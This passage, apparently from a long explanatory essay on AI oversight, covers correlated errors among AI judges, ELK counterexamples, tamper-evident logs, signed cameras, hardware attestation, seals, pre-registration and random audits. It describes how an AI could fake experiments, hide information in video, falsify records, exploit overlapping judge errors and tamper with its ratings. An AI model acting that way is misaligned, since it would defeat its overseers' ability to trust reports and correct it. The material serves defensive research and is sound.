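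Testing is rarely enough to establish that channels are independent. If three independent channels each fail once in 10,000 uses, all three will fail together once in a trillion uses, which is too rare for anyone to check by running trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

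### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This is as reliable as the theory predicts only if the programs' failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted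 version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Contact between the students does not seem to explain this, because the shared failures the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

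Knight and Leveson tested only one problem. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters objected so strongly that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A recent repetition with AI systems in place of the students supports the original result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*) gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the acceptance tests. On a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many of them contained the same mistake, which was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing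 them.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But voting removed rare, individual errors much better than common ones. It made almost no difference at the 95th percentile, where single programs had 429 failures and groups of three had 419.

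*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That figure fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model, so using different models gives some protection, though much less than if their failures were independent.

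### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other models, and they sometimes combine several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided how the two sentences in each pair were logically related, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

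Kohli measured how many independent judges the panel was really worth. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The best single judge did as well as the panel, which was right on 72 percent of questions. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even when the method had access to the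 correct answers.

Some of these errors may be defensible, because people disagree on many of the questions. The models are also no longer the best available, but better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

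This affects how a judge scores other models, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

Different kinds of judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which only assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no reasoning. When one of these, Jev, was most confident and wrong, current language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. For the other decision model the figure was 86.5 percent, and more expensive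 language models repeated the errors too. On graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters, although Rao and Callison-Burch say that noisy human labels or a shared tendency to score low could produce this pattern.

In all three studies of AI judges, the shared errors arose without anyone trying to cause them. A system that optimised its work for such a panel's approval would have an incentive to find answers that all the judges wrongly accept. There are more of these answers when the judges' mistakes overlap more.

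### Experiments after the fact

An overseer who doubts the existing channels can add another by running an experiment after the AI has acted. The owners of the SmartVault might ask a second AI to find a test that would expose a fake diamond or an empty room. The second AI could, for example, guide them through building an X-ray machine. Such a test has an advantage over a fixed camera because the first AI may not have known it was coming.

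The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this could fail. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge.) Like the original thought experiment, it deals only with worst cases.

There may be no experiment that would reveal the problem. The AI may have compromised the equipment that carries out the experiment or the instruments that record the result, so that the owners see something quite different from what happens. In an extreme version, it has filled the room with tiny machines that imitate whatever they replaced. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. The X-ray machine then doesn't count as another sound observer, because the AI controls what it shows.

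The owners might try to avoid this by using the AI's own sensors and equipment for the experiment, since the AI relies on them. But it may have since built other tools for itself. It could also make a sensor mislead people while keeping it useful to itself, for instance by hiding the real information in tiny variations in a harmless-looking video. And it might have reasons to tamper even if doing so somewhat reduced its own abilities.

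Another objection is that an AI asked for evidence of interference could propose an experiment that itself interferes with a sound camera, then present the result as proof. If it could do this in any room, the result would not show whether the camera in question had already been tampered with. The owners could insist on experiments simple enough to understand fully, but they would then have to outwit a very capable manipulator using only methods they could have thought of themselves.

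A more promising idea is to measure how long the experiment has to be. Revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than faking it from nothing, so the owners could treat a room as suspicious if a short series of actions produces signs of interference. The Alignment Research Center has a counterexample to this as well, in which an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering and leaves a room where it takes N steps to undo the work and reveal it.

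| N | Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 200 | 2,100 | 200 |

By this formula, faking the evidence in an untouched room takes a little over 100 steps. The AI that spent 200 steps tampering is easy to catch, because 10 steps are far fewer than 100. After 1,100 steps, the room looks about as innocent as an untouched one. (The Alignment Research Center describes it as looking more innocent, but by its own numbers the two are roughly equal.) After 2,100 steps, the room clearly looks more innocent than an untouched one, so the test catches careless tampering but misses the most thorough tampering.

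The owners could also interrupt the AI partway through to try to catch the tampering while it is still visible. They might compare its plan with similar plans that lead to obvious tampering, such as a camera feed that shows something impossible. This works only if small changes to a plan with hidden tampering would make the tampering visible. An AI could defeat the comparison by first installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan would then stop the AI before it tampered with anything, so the owners would have no visible case to compare.

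## Tamper-evident sensors and records

Engineers often cannot prevent interference with a sensor or record, such as an important meter on an electricity grid. Instead, they make the sensor or record *tamper-evident*, so that interference leaves a trace that someone can find later.

Suppose the SmartVault's camera produces a photograph of the diamond dated 3 March. The owners might want the photograph to support four separate claims:

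| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the photograph since capture | A digest computed at capture |
| It came from the vault's camera | A digital signature |
| The camera took it on 3 March | A timestamp from an outside party |
| The real diamond was on the pedestal | Nothing in the file |

A *digest* is a short number that a *hash function* computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the digest, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file with the same digest. A *digital signature* is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

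Cryptography cannot verify the fourth claim because it applies only after a reading exists. The camera turns the scene into pixels O, computes the digest H(O) and signs it. If a glass copy is on the pedestal, the camera signs the digest of that image instead, and the signature is just as valid. A staged scene therefore passes every cryptographic check, as does a false caption attached by a legitimate signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the general point that signed provenance records can be cryptographically valid and still misleading.

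### A chain of three readings

A digest protects one file. A *hash chain* protects a series of records by working each digest into the next. Suppose the gauge at the North water plant measures contamination, the legal limit is 20, and three days' readings are 13, 48 and 16. A toy hash function is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new reading, squares the result and keeps the last three digits:

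- Day 1: (7 × 0 + 13)² = 169, so the digest is 169.
- Day 2: (7 × 169 + 48)² = 1,515,361, so the digest is 361.
- Day 3: (7 × 361 + 16)² = 6,466,849, so the digest is 849.

Someone who wants to hide the second day's contamination changes 48 to 18. Recomputing the chain then gives different digests from that day on:

| Reading | Original digest | Recomputed digest |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 169 | 169 |
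| 48, changed to 18 | 361 | 401 |
| 16 | 849 | 329 |

If the forger changes only the reading, an inspector computes 401 where the record has 361. If the forger also replaces 361 with 401, the third digest no longer follows from the second. Deleting the second day's entry fails too, because the third digest would then have to be 601.

But the forger can recompute the whole chain and store 169, 401 and 329. This chain is consistent, so only someone who already holds the original digest, 849, can tell that it is false. With a hash chain, guarding a long record therefore only requires guarding its latest digest.

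The toy function is also too weak for real use, because a second-day reading of 86 would give the same digest as 48. No known method can find such a match for a standard function like SHA-256.

### Witnesses and transparency logs

The plant can protect its latest digest by giving copies to outsiders, such as a newspaper, a university and the regulator. Anyone who later rewrites the readings would have to change every outside copy to avoid detection.

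Publication also helps to date the record. If a newspaper prints the digest on Thursday, the readings existed by Thursday. Publication doesn't show that the readings are as recent as claimed, but including the winning numbers from Monday's lottery in the record can, because nobody could have known them before the draw. Between Monday's draw and Thursday's publication, the chain establishes the order of the readings but not the exact time of each.

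A dishonest record-keeper might try to show different histories to different people. The residents see a log with a reading of 48, the regulator sees one with 18, and each log is internally consistent. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a system for this situation, in which nobody trusts the organisation that keeps the log. Each time it adds an entry, it must sign and publish a *commitment*, a digest of the entire log so far. Whoever submitted the entry immediately passes the commitment to independent auditors, who can demand two kinds of proof:

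- A *membership proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log a commitment covers.
- An *incremental proof* shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order.

With a simple hash chain, these proofs are slow to check because the auditor has to go through all the entries in between. Crosby and Wallach arrange the digests in a tree instead. The bottom row holds a digest of each entry, and each row above holds a digest of each pair in the row below, up to a single digest at the top. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes the same arrangement in the software behind public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine.

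In a log with four entries, proving that the third is present takes only that entry, the digest of the fourth, and the digest that covers the first two. The auditor combines them and checks whether the result matches the published top digest. The difference in proof size between a tree and a hash chain grows with the log. For 80 million entries, the tree is 27 levels deep, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

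The system needs only one incorruptible auditor, as long as the relevant commitments reach that auditor. Two signed commitments that contradict each other prove that the record-keeper cheated, whoever presents them. Because the auditors don't have to vote, q + 1 of them are enough when up to q are corrupt, rather than the more than 2q observers required earlier. But the contradiction doesn't show which history is true. The record-keeper can also alter an entry without being caught if it can predict that nobody will check it.

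The record-keeper can't secretly remove an entry that an auditor has seen, but an event that no one submitted leaves no gap in the log. Crosby and Wallach also accept that a malicious client can submit garbage. If an AI stages a clean water sample for the gauge, the log preserves the false reading just as it would a true one.

### Keys that change with every entry

Some sensors can't send every reading to outsiders as it is made. A gauge at a remote pumping station might contact headquarters once a week, which gives an intruder several days to rewrite its stored readings. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the readings made before the break-in by changing the key after each one:

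1. The station and a trusted server begin with the same secret key, A₀.
2. For each entry j, the station computes a chain digest Yⱼ, as in the example above, and uses the current key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for it.
3. The station then computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

The server knows A₀, so it can work out every later key and check every code. An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or produce a valid code for an altered version of any of the first 100 entries.

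The intruder can still delete the old entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something physical, such as a paper printout or a write-once disc. Their scheme ensures that the server detects the loss the next time the station makes contact. The server has already acknowledged the start of the log, so the intruder cannot claim that no log existed. A properly finished log also has a closing entry, which the intruder can't forge to make a shortened log look complete.

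Nothing protects the entries made after the break-in, because the station then records whatever the intruder wants. The station should therefore report more often if its designers expect more frequent break-ins. If they expected one every minute, it would have to report at least every minute, and the changing keys would add little.

This makes the scheme useful against an AI that gains access to the station partway through, but much less useful against one that ran the station from the first day, since that AI could keep a copy of A₀ and later rewrite anything it had not yet sent. The server must also remain trustworthy, because it can compute all the keys and so could forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey suggest having separate machines record each other's latest digests, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once. These protections don't ensure that the gauge is measuring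 the right water, so a gauge placed in clean water would still produce a valid log if the town drank from another pipe.

### Signed cameras

For photographs and video, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera that follows it computes a digest of the image, adds statements about how and when it made the image, and signs them together in a bundle called a *manifest*. A certificate from an approved authority links the camera's key to the type of device. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

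The C2PA standard became stricter in 2026. Kaptur (2026), a site that covers the photography industry, reported from an April meeting of news organisations that signers could at first join the trusted list by doing little more than emailing a certificate. Now signatures count as trusted only if they come from products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates also indicate how secure the signing device is. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that adds trusted timestamps to signed photographs. As of December, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* supported only still images.

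The signature is only as trustworthy as the path from the image sensor to the signing software. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes the weakness of signing in ordinary software on an unsecured device. The software can certify that it received certain pixels, but it cannot verify that they came from the sensor.

Nikon's Z6III, a dedicated camera, had a similar weakness. Nikon added C2PA signing to it in an update on August 27, 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would accept a picture from a camera without C2PA and sign the combined image. Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture.

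C2PA claims on its website that faking its credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards" (*FAQs*). Horshack did not break any: the camera's signature was genuine, and the digest matched the image. But the credentials falsely implied that the camera had photographed the scene.

Withdrawing trust from the affected cameras was also difficult. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, Nikon told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that the available tools for checking photographs did not look for invalidated certificates by default, and that a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's service. The signing service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon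 Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard. They found problems with all three of the claims that cryptography ought to be able to support:

- **Alteration.** The standard lets a device leave some parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with the location, and the researchers changed the location in one photograph without a checking tool noticing.
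- **Device.** Tools do not have to check whether a certificate has been withdrawn. One approved tool still accepted the signature on a Nikon Z6III forgery after Nikon had revoked the certificate, and another rejected it without mentioning the revocation.
- **Time.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it with another.

They blame the way the standard combines its cryptographic parts, not the parts themselves. The flaws should therefore be fixable, for instance by requiring tools to check for withdrawn certificates. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They also doubt that the conformance programme does enough, because it relies largely on manufacturers' reports about their own products.

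Some signed files also stop passing verification as they age, which matters if the outcome will be judged decades later. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. In principle, a trusted timestamp solves this by showing that the certificate was valid when the camera signed the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification says that signatures with such timestamps can be checked indefinitely, but that assurance is unreliable if an attacker can replace the timestamp.

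On the open internet, a missing manifest is weak evidence of tampering, because screenshots and most uploads remove manifests. An AI could therefore strip the manifest from an inconvenient photograph without making anyone suspicious. An overseer who owns the cameras can require each one to deliver a signed frame every second and treat any gap as a reason to investigate.

A scene can be staged no matter who owns the cameras. Sony's cameras record depth information so that its service can distinguish a real object from a picture on a screen. That would catch a photograph held up to the lens, but not a glass diamond, which is as three-dimensional as a real one. Sony acknowledges that its service does not verify claims about what a photo shows. Viewers may overlook this limit. In a study of about 2,000 news consumers that Kaptur describes, information about an image's provenance increased trust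 in both the image and its source, so a signature could make a staged scene more convincing.

The overseer must also rely on the manufacturer's software, the authority that issues certificates and the tool that checks them. The secret key is another weak point, because whoever holds the camera also holds the key. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results. They recommend building in a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the key and the signing process.

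### Chips that report which software they run

A related technique, *hardware attestation*, lets an overseer check from a distance what software a computer has loaded. The processor computes a digest of the software and signs the digest with a key meant never to leave the chip. The overseer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the digest matches that of the approved software. Intel, AMD and Nvidia combine attestation with *trusted execution environments*, protected areas that are supposed to keep a program and its data safe even from the person who runs the machine.

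In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that someone with physical access to a server can recover secret keys by attaching a device that captures traffic between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two other attacks had been released only weeks earlier.

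An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make a false report look genuine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about the attack, describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest level of trust even though its digests were nonsense. The researchers also showed that stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's attestation, making work appear to run in a protected environment when it did not.

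*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD said it planned no fix because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks, and that Intel took the same position. Their position is defensible if the main worry is a remote hacker, and attestation still makes remote attacks harder. The attack was on servers, so it does not show that a camera's secure enclave would fail the same way. But the technology is least reliable when the machine's owner is the suspect. An AI that runs a data centre might have robots or staff who can open the servers, and an overseer who posted guards to prevent this would have to trust the guards.

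If the overseer requires a fresh report from each machine every hour, it should treat any machine that fails to send one as corrupt until someone has examined it. This doesn't detect machines the overseer doesn't know about, because it expects no reports from them.

A genuine attestation report shows only which software is running, and approved software can have faults. A Z6III with perfect attestation would have correctly reported that it was running Nikon's official software, which contained the flaw. Attestation also does not verify the software's inputs. An approved program that calculates water quality will give a false result if someone puts the sensor in a bucket of clean water.

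### Seals in nuclear safeguards

For decades, nuclear inspectors have had to deal with hosts they may not trust. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, puts seals on containers and equipment and returns months or years later to see whether anyone has opened them. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the traditional seal as a coin-sized metal cap that closes a loop of wire and has unique markings inside. Inspectors cut it off and take it to Vienna to be checked. They can check a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, on the spot by comparing photographs of it with reference pictures from the day it was attached. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021.

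Seals also protect the IAEA's own equipment, including surveillance cameras that monitor the material unattended between visits. The seal shows whether someone has opened the camera.

A seal is meant to reveal tampering, but unlike a lock, it does not keep anyone out. *Defeating* a seal means getting past it without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would detect. Tearing it off doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it is gone. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported defeating all 94 designs they tested at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Johnston later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, where his team had studied 244 designs by 2010, according to Johnston and Warner's *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (2010).

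| | Los Alamos | Argonne |
|---|---|---|
| Seal designs studied | 94 | 244 |
| Mean time for an attack | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time for an attack | Not given | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $78 |

Price was a poor indicator of a seal's security in the Los Alamos tests. Each extra dollar added less than one second, on average, to the time it took to defeat the seal.

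The times are for practised attackers who faced only the seal, without guards or the risk of an unexpected visit, so the results don't show how often seals fail in use. Only 19 percent of the Argonne designs had a role in nuclear safeguards, and the IAEA adopted its newer seal after both studies. Still, the results show that a seal is weak evidence unless the overseer knows how well it withstands a skilled attack.

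The inspector's skill matters as much as the seal. At a 2006 conference, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packaged products, some of which a student had tampered with using simple methods. The experts did statistically no better than random guessing. Johnston and Warner say that most attacks on seals have cheap countermeasures, but inspectors need to know what to look for and practise on real examples.

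Johnston and Warner also propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret and erases it when someone opens the seal. The secret's presence shows that nobody has opened the seal. An ordinary seal stores evidence of opening, and an attacker can erase that evidence or fit a fresh copy of the seal. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker has no evidence to erase and would have to recover a secret that no longer exists. Schneier and Kelsey's logs rely on the same principle, since the station erases each old key before an intruder can reach it.

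The idea also works for continuous monitoring. An attacker can silence an ordinary burglar alarm by blocking its signal. Johnston and Warner's alternative regularly sends a brief "all OK" message whose correct value changes over time and is known only to the owners. If the messages stop, the owners know something is wrong. The system still has to detect the intruder before it can stop sending, and must have reliable batteries and few false alarms.

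An absent record is harder to interpret when inspectors have lost all access. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without declarations and access, the agency "would not be able to conclude" that no one had diverted declared nuclear material (IAEA, 2026).

The agency treated the gap as a loss of knowledge, not as proof of guilt or innocence. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran had earlier removed monitoring equipment and later reinstalled some of it, but reinstalled equipment cannot show what happened while it was gone.

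A seal doesn't detect staging that happened before it was applied. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since an inspector closed it, so the inspector has to know what was inside at the time. The owners of the SmartVault face the same difficulty if they try to seal the diamond itself. They could embed a chip that holds a secret and have it respond to a new, unpredictable challenge in every frame of the camera's footage. An old recording would then fail because its responses would be wrong. The AI would have to extract the secret, relay the responses from somewhere else, or move the chip into a glass copy without triggering the sensors that are supposed to erase the secret. If it managed to move the chip, the responses would still be correct even though the diamond was gone.

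## Fixing the judgement before the system acts

Seals and signatures protect evidence once it exists. In a *pre-committed measurement*, the overseer fixes the criteria, timing or method of the judgement before the AI acts, so that nothing the AI does later can change them. The overseer might publish or seal the criteria, plan checks that the AI cannot predict, or evaluate a proposed action before it can affect the judge.

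### Choosing the criteria in advance

Suppose an AI runs a town's water supply for a year, and twenty indicators, such as complaints, leaks and hospital visits, could reasonably measure how well it did. The AI has improved nothing, but each indicator has a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If the AI also writes the annual report, it can build the report around that indicator. The overseer can prevent this through *pre-registration*, which means announcing before the year begins which indicator will count, what value it must reach and when someone will measure it. The chance of a lucky pass then falls to 0.05.

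*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) applies the idea to advice from AI systems. Developers often train these systems on ratings from people, who tend to reward agreement over correction. Kazeev and Phan would instead judge a business plan by whether the business proves viable and a clinical recommendation by what happens to the patient, using measures registered in advance. They acknowledge that choosing the measure can be a value judgement, since one could score educational advice by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion.

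Kazeev and Phan also point out that a well-chosen measure can reward deception. Patients follow a treatment more reliably if they have inflated confidence in it, so an AI graded only on results would learn to exaggerate. The patients do get better, and the measurements are correct, but the AI has misled them. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint that good results cannot override.

If the overseer publishes the criteria, the AI learns which readings to falsify. The overseer can instead publish only a cryptographic hash of the criteria, with random text added before hashing so that nobody can find them by guessing, and reveal them when the judgement is due. Suppose the true values of all twenty indicators are bad and the AI can falsify any five. The overseer has secretly chosen four and will give a good verdict only if all four look good. There are 15,504 ways to choose five indicators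 out of twenty, and only 16 of them include all four that count. An AI choosing at random would therefore succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas an AI that knew the four would always succeed.

The AI can do better than chance if it can guess the criteria from the overseer's past interests. Sealing gives no protection if the AI can falsify all twenty indicators, for example by changing one program that computes them all. Sealed criteria also work only once, because the next system may know them. An AI cannot deliberately pursue a goal it hasn't been told about, so the overseer has to announce the general aim, such as clean water, and seal only the specific measurements.

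A fixed criterion also cannot take account of what people learn later. American law on air quality includes a compromise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common pollutants and must review them every five years in light of current science, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). In February 2024 the agency lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A county with a steady average of 11 would fail the new limit, but would still pass if the old one had been permanent.

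An AI that cannot alter the readings might still loosen the limit by influencing the research behind a scheduled review. The overseer can reduce this risk by fixing in advance who may revise the criteria and on what evidence, and by publishing the verdict under both the old and the new criteria. People can then see how much of an apparent improvement came from the revision.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a similar tension in automated science. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, but one who rewards only compliance with a pre-registered plan may restrict the system too much for it to discover anything.

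### Checks that the system cannot predict

Fixed criteria determine how the overseer will interpret the readings, but the readings themselves may still be false. Checking all of them is usually too expensive, so the overseer might check a random share. If each item has an independent probability f of selection, and a check always exposes a falsified item, the probability of catching at least one of m falsified items is

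1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 0.05, this gives:

| Falsified items | Probability of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Checking 5 percent of the items therefore protects well against an AI that has to falsify 60 water tests to make a bad year look good, but poorly against one that needs only a single false record, such as the certificate that allows a new reservoir to open. To catch one falsified item with probability 0.95, the overseer would have to check 95 percent of all items.

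The overseer can save effort by identifying the items that could each decide the verdict alone and checking all of them. The overseer can also design the verdict so that no single item decides it. The AI would then have to falsify many items to change the verdict, which would make random checks effective again.

The checks also have to be reliable. If a check exposes a falsified item only half the time, the probability of catching at least one in 60 checks falls from 0.95 to 0.78.

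These figures assume that the AI cannot predict which items the overseer will check. If it can, it falsifies only the others, and every probability in the table drops to zero. It may not need to know the whole selection. For example, if inspectors never visit remote pumping stations, an AI can safely falsify their records.

Air monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when the measurement schedule is public. Many particle pollution monitors ran only one day in six, which cost roughly half as much per site as daily monitoring, and the EPA published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

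The satellite detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day, and it disappeared elsewhere when a monitor was retired. Local governments may have contributed, because on monitored days cities were 10 percent more likely to issue air-quality warnings asking residents to pollute less.

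The monitors in this case could be accurate. The air really was cleaner on monitored days. The mistake was to treat those days as typical of the year.

The EPA Office of Inspector General later found larger gaps using other data. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on offline days at sites that ran one day in three, and about 4 percent higher at sites that were supposed to run daily. A published calendar does not easily explain the second figure, because daily sites have no scheduled days off. The office warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expected bad air, but stressed that its analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. Among the sites with worse air on offline days, 18 percent would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it once the gap was taken into account.

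The EPA agreed to restrict the schedule to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This makes it harder for factories to plan around the monitors, but local agencies still have the dates, and Zou's evidence suggests that local governments may be part of the problem. Because the cycle is regular, anyone who sees a monitor that runs every sixth day also knows when it will run next. The EPA chose a cycle partly because random monitoring would have cost more to administer. It has also agreed to screen sites regularly against alternative measurements, which would help even if the schedule leaked.

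Election officials can make the selection of ballots for an audit both unpredictable and open to inspection. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* describes how numerous people, including members of the public, roll ten-sided dice to produce a long number. A public program combines this number with a list of the ballots to select the ones for audit, and observers can run the program themselves to confirm the selection. Officials have to finalize the records before anyone rolls the dice. Otherwise, someone who knew the number could use the program to find out which ballots would escape the audit.

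An AI might also influence the draw. A random 5 percent check misses all 60 falsified items about once in 22 draws, so an AI that could secretly discard a draw and repeat it would need about 22 attempts, on average, to pass the audit. Rolling dice in public makes this difficult. Alternatively, several people can each write down a secret digit, add the digits and use the last digit of the total. The result is random if at least one person chooses their digit at random and nobody can choose a digit after seeing the others. The same draw can decide which auditor checks which item.

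Even a perfectly random check can fail if the AI has time to respond to it. If an inspector arrives unannounced to test the tap water, the AI could flush the pipes with clean water while she unpacks her equipment. It is safer to check something the AI can no longer change, such as water samples kept in sealed storage since last month.

### Judging an action before it can affect the judge

Random checks are meant to catch falsification after it happens. During training, it may be possible to remove some of the incentive to falsify. The simplest way is for the agent to describe each action to a supervisor, who rates it before the agent carries it out. If the agent proposes to tamper with the rating system, the supervisor rates that proposal while the system still works. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval and consider it impractical, because the agent would have to wait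 for a person at every step.

In their alternative, *decoupled approval*, mentioned earlier, the agent carries out one action, a, and only asks the supervisor about a second, independently drawn action, k. The supervisor can rate k after a has been carried out, so a may have corrupted the rating. The agent uses that rating to make k more or less likely in future, and learns nothing from the result of a.

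An example from the same paper has two actions, which can be thought of as working and tampering. The supervisor's true rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next rating.

| Action taken | Rating received for working | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent receives a rating only for the action it has just taken. It gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent can receive any of the four ratings, and working is rated 1 higher than tampering in both rows. If the agent tampers half the time, the average rating is 6 for working and 5 for tampering. The extra 10 raises both averages equally, so working still has the higher rating.

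The general proof uses the *policy gradient*, a standard way of training an agent. Let π(k) be the probability that the agent chooses k, let δ(k) be the supervisor's true rating of k, and let c be the amount that the agent's action adds to the rating. The expression ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. Training moves the policy in this direction in proportion to the rating, so the expected change is

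E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

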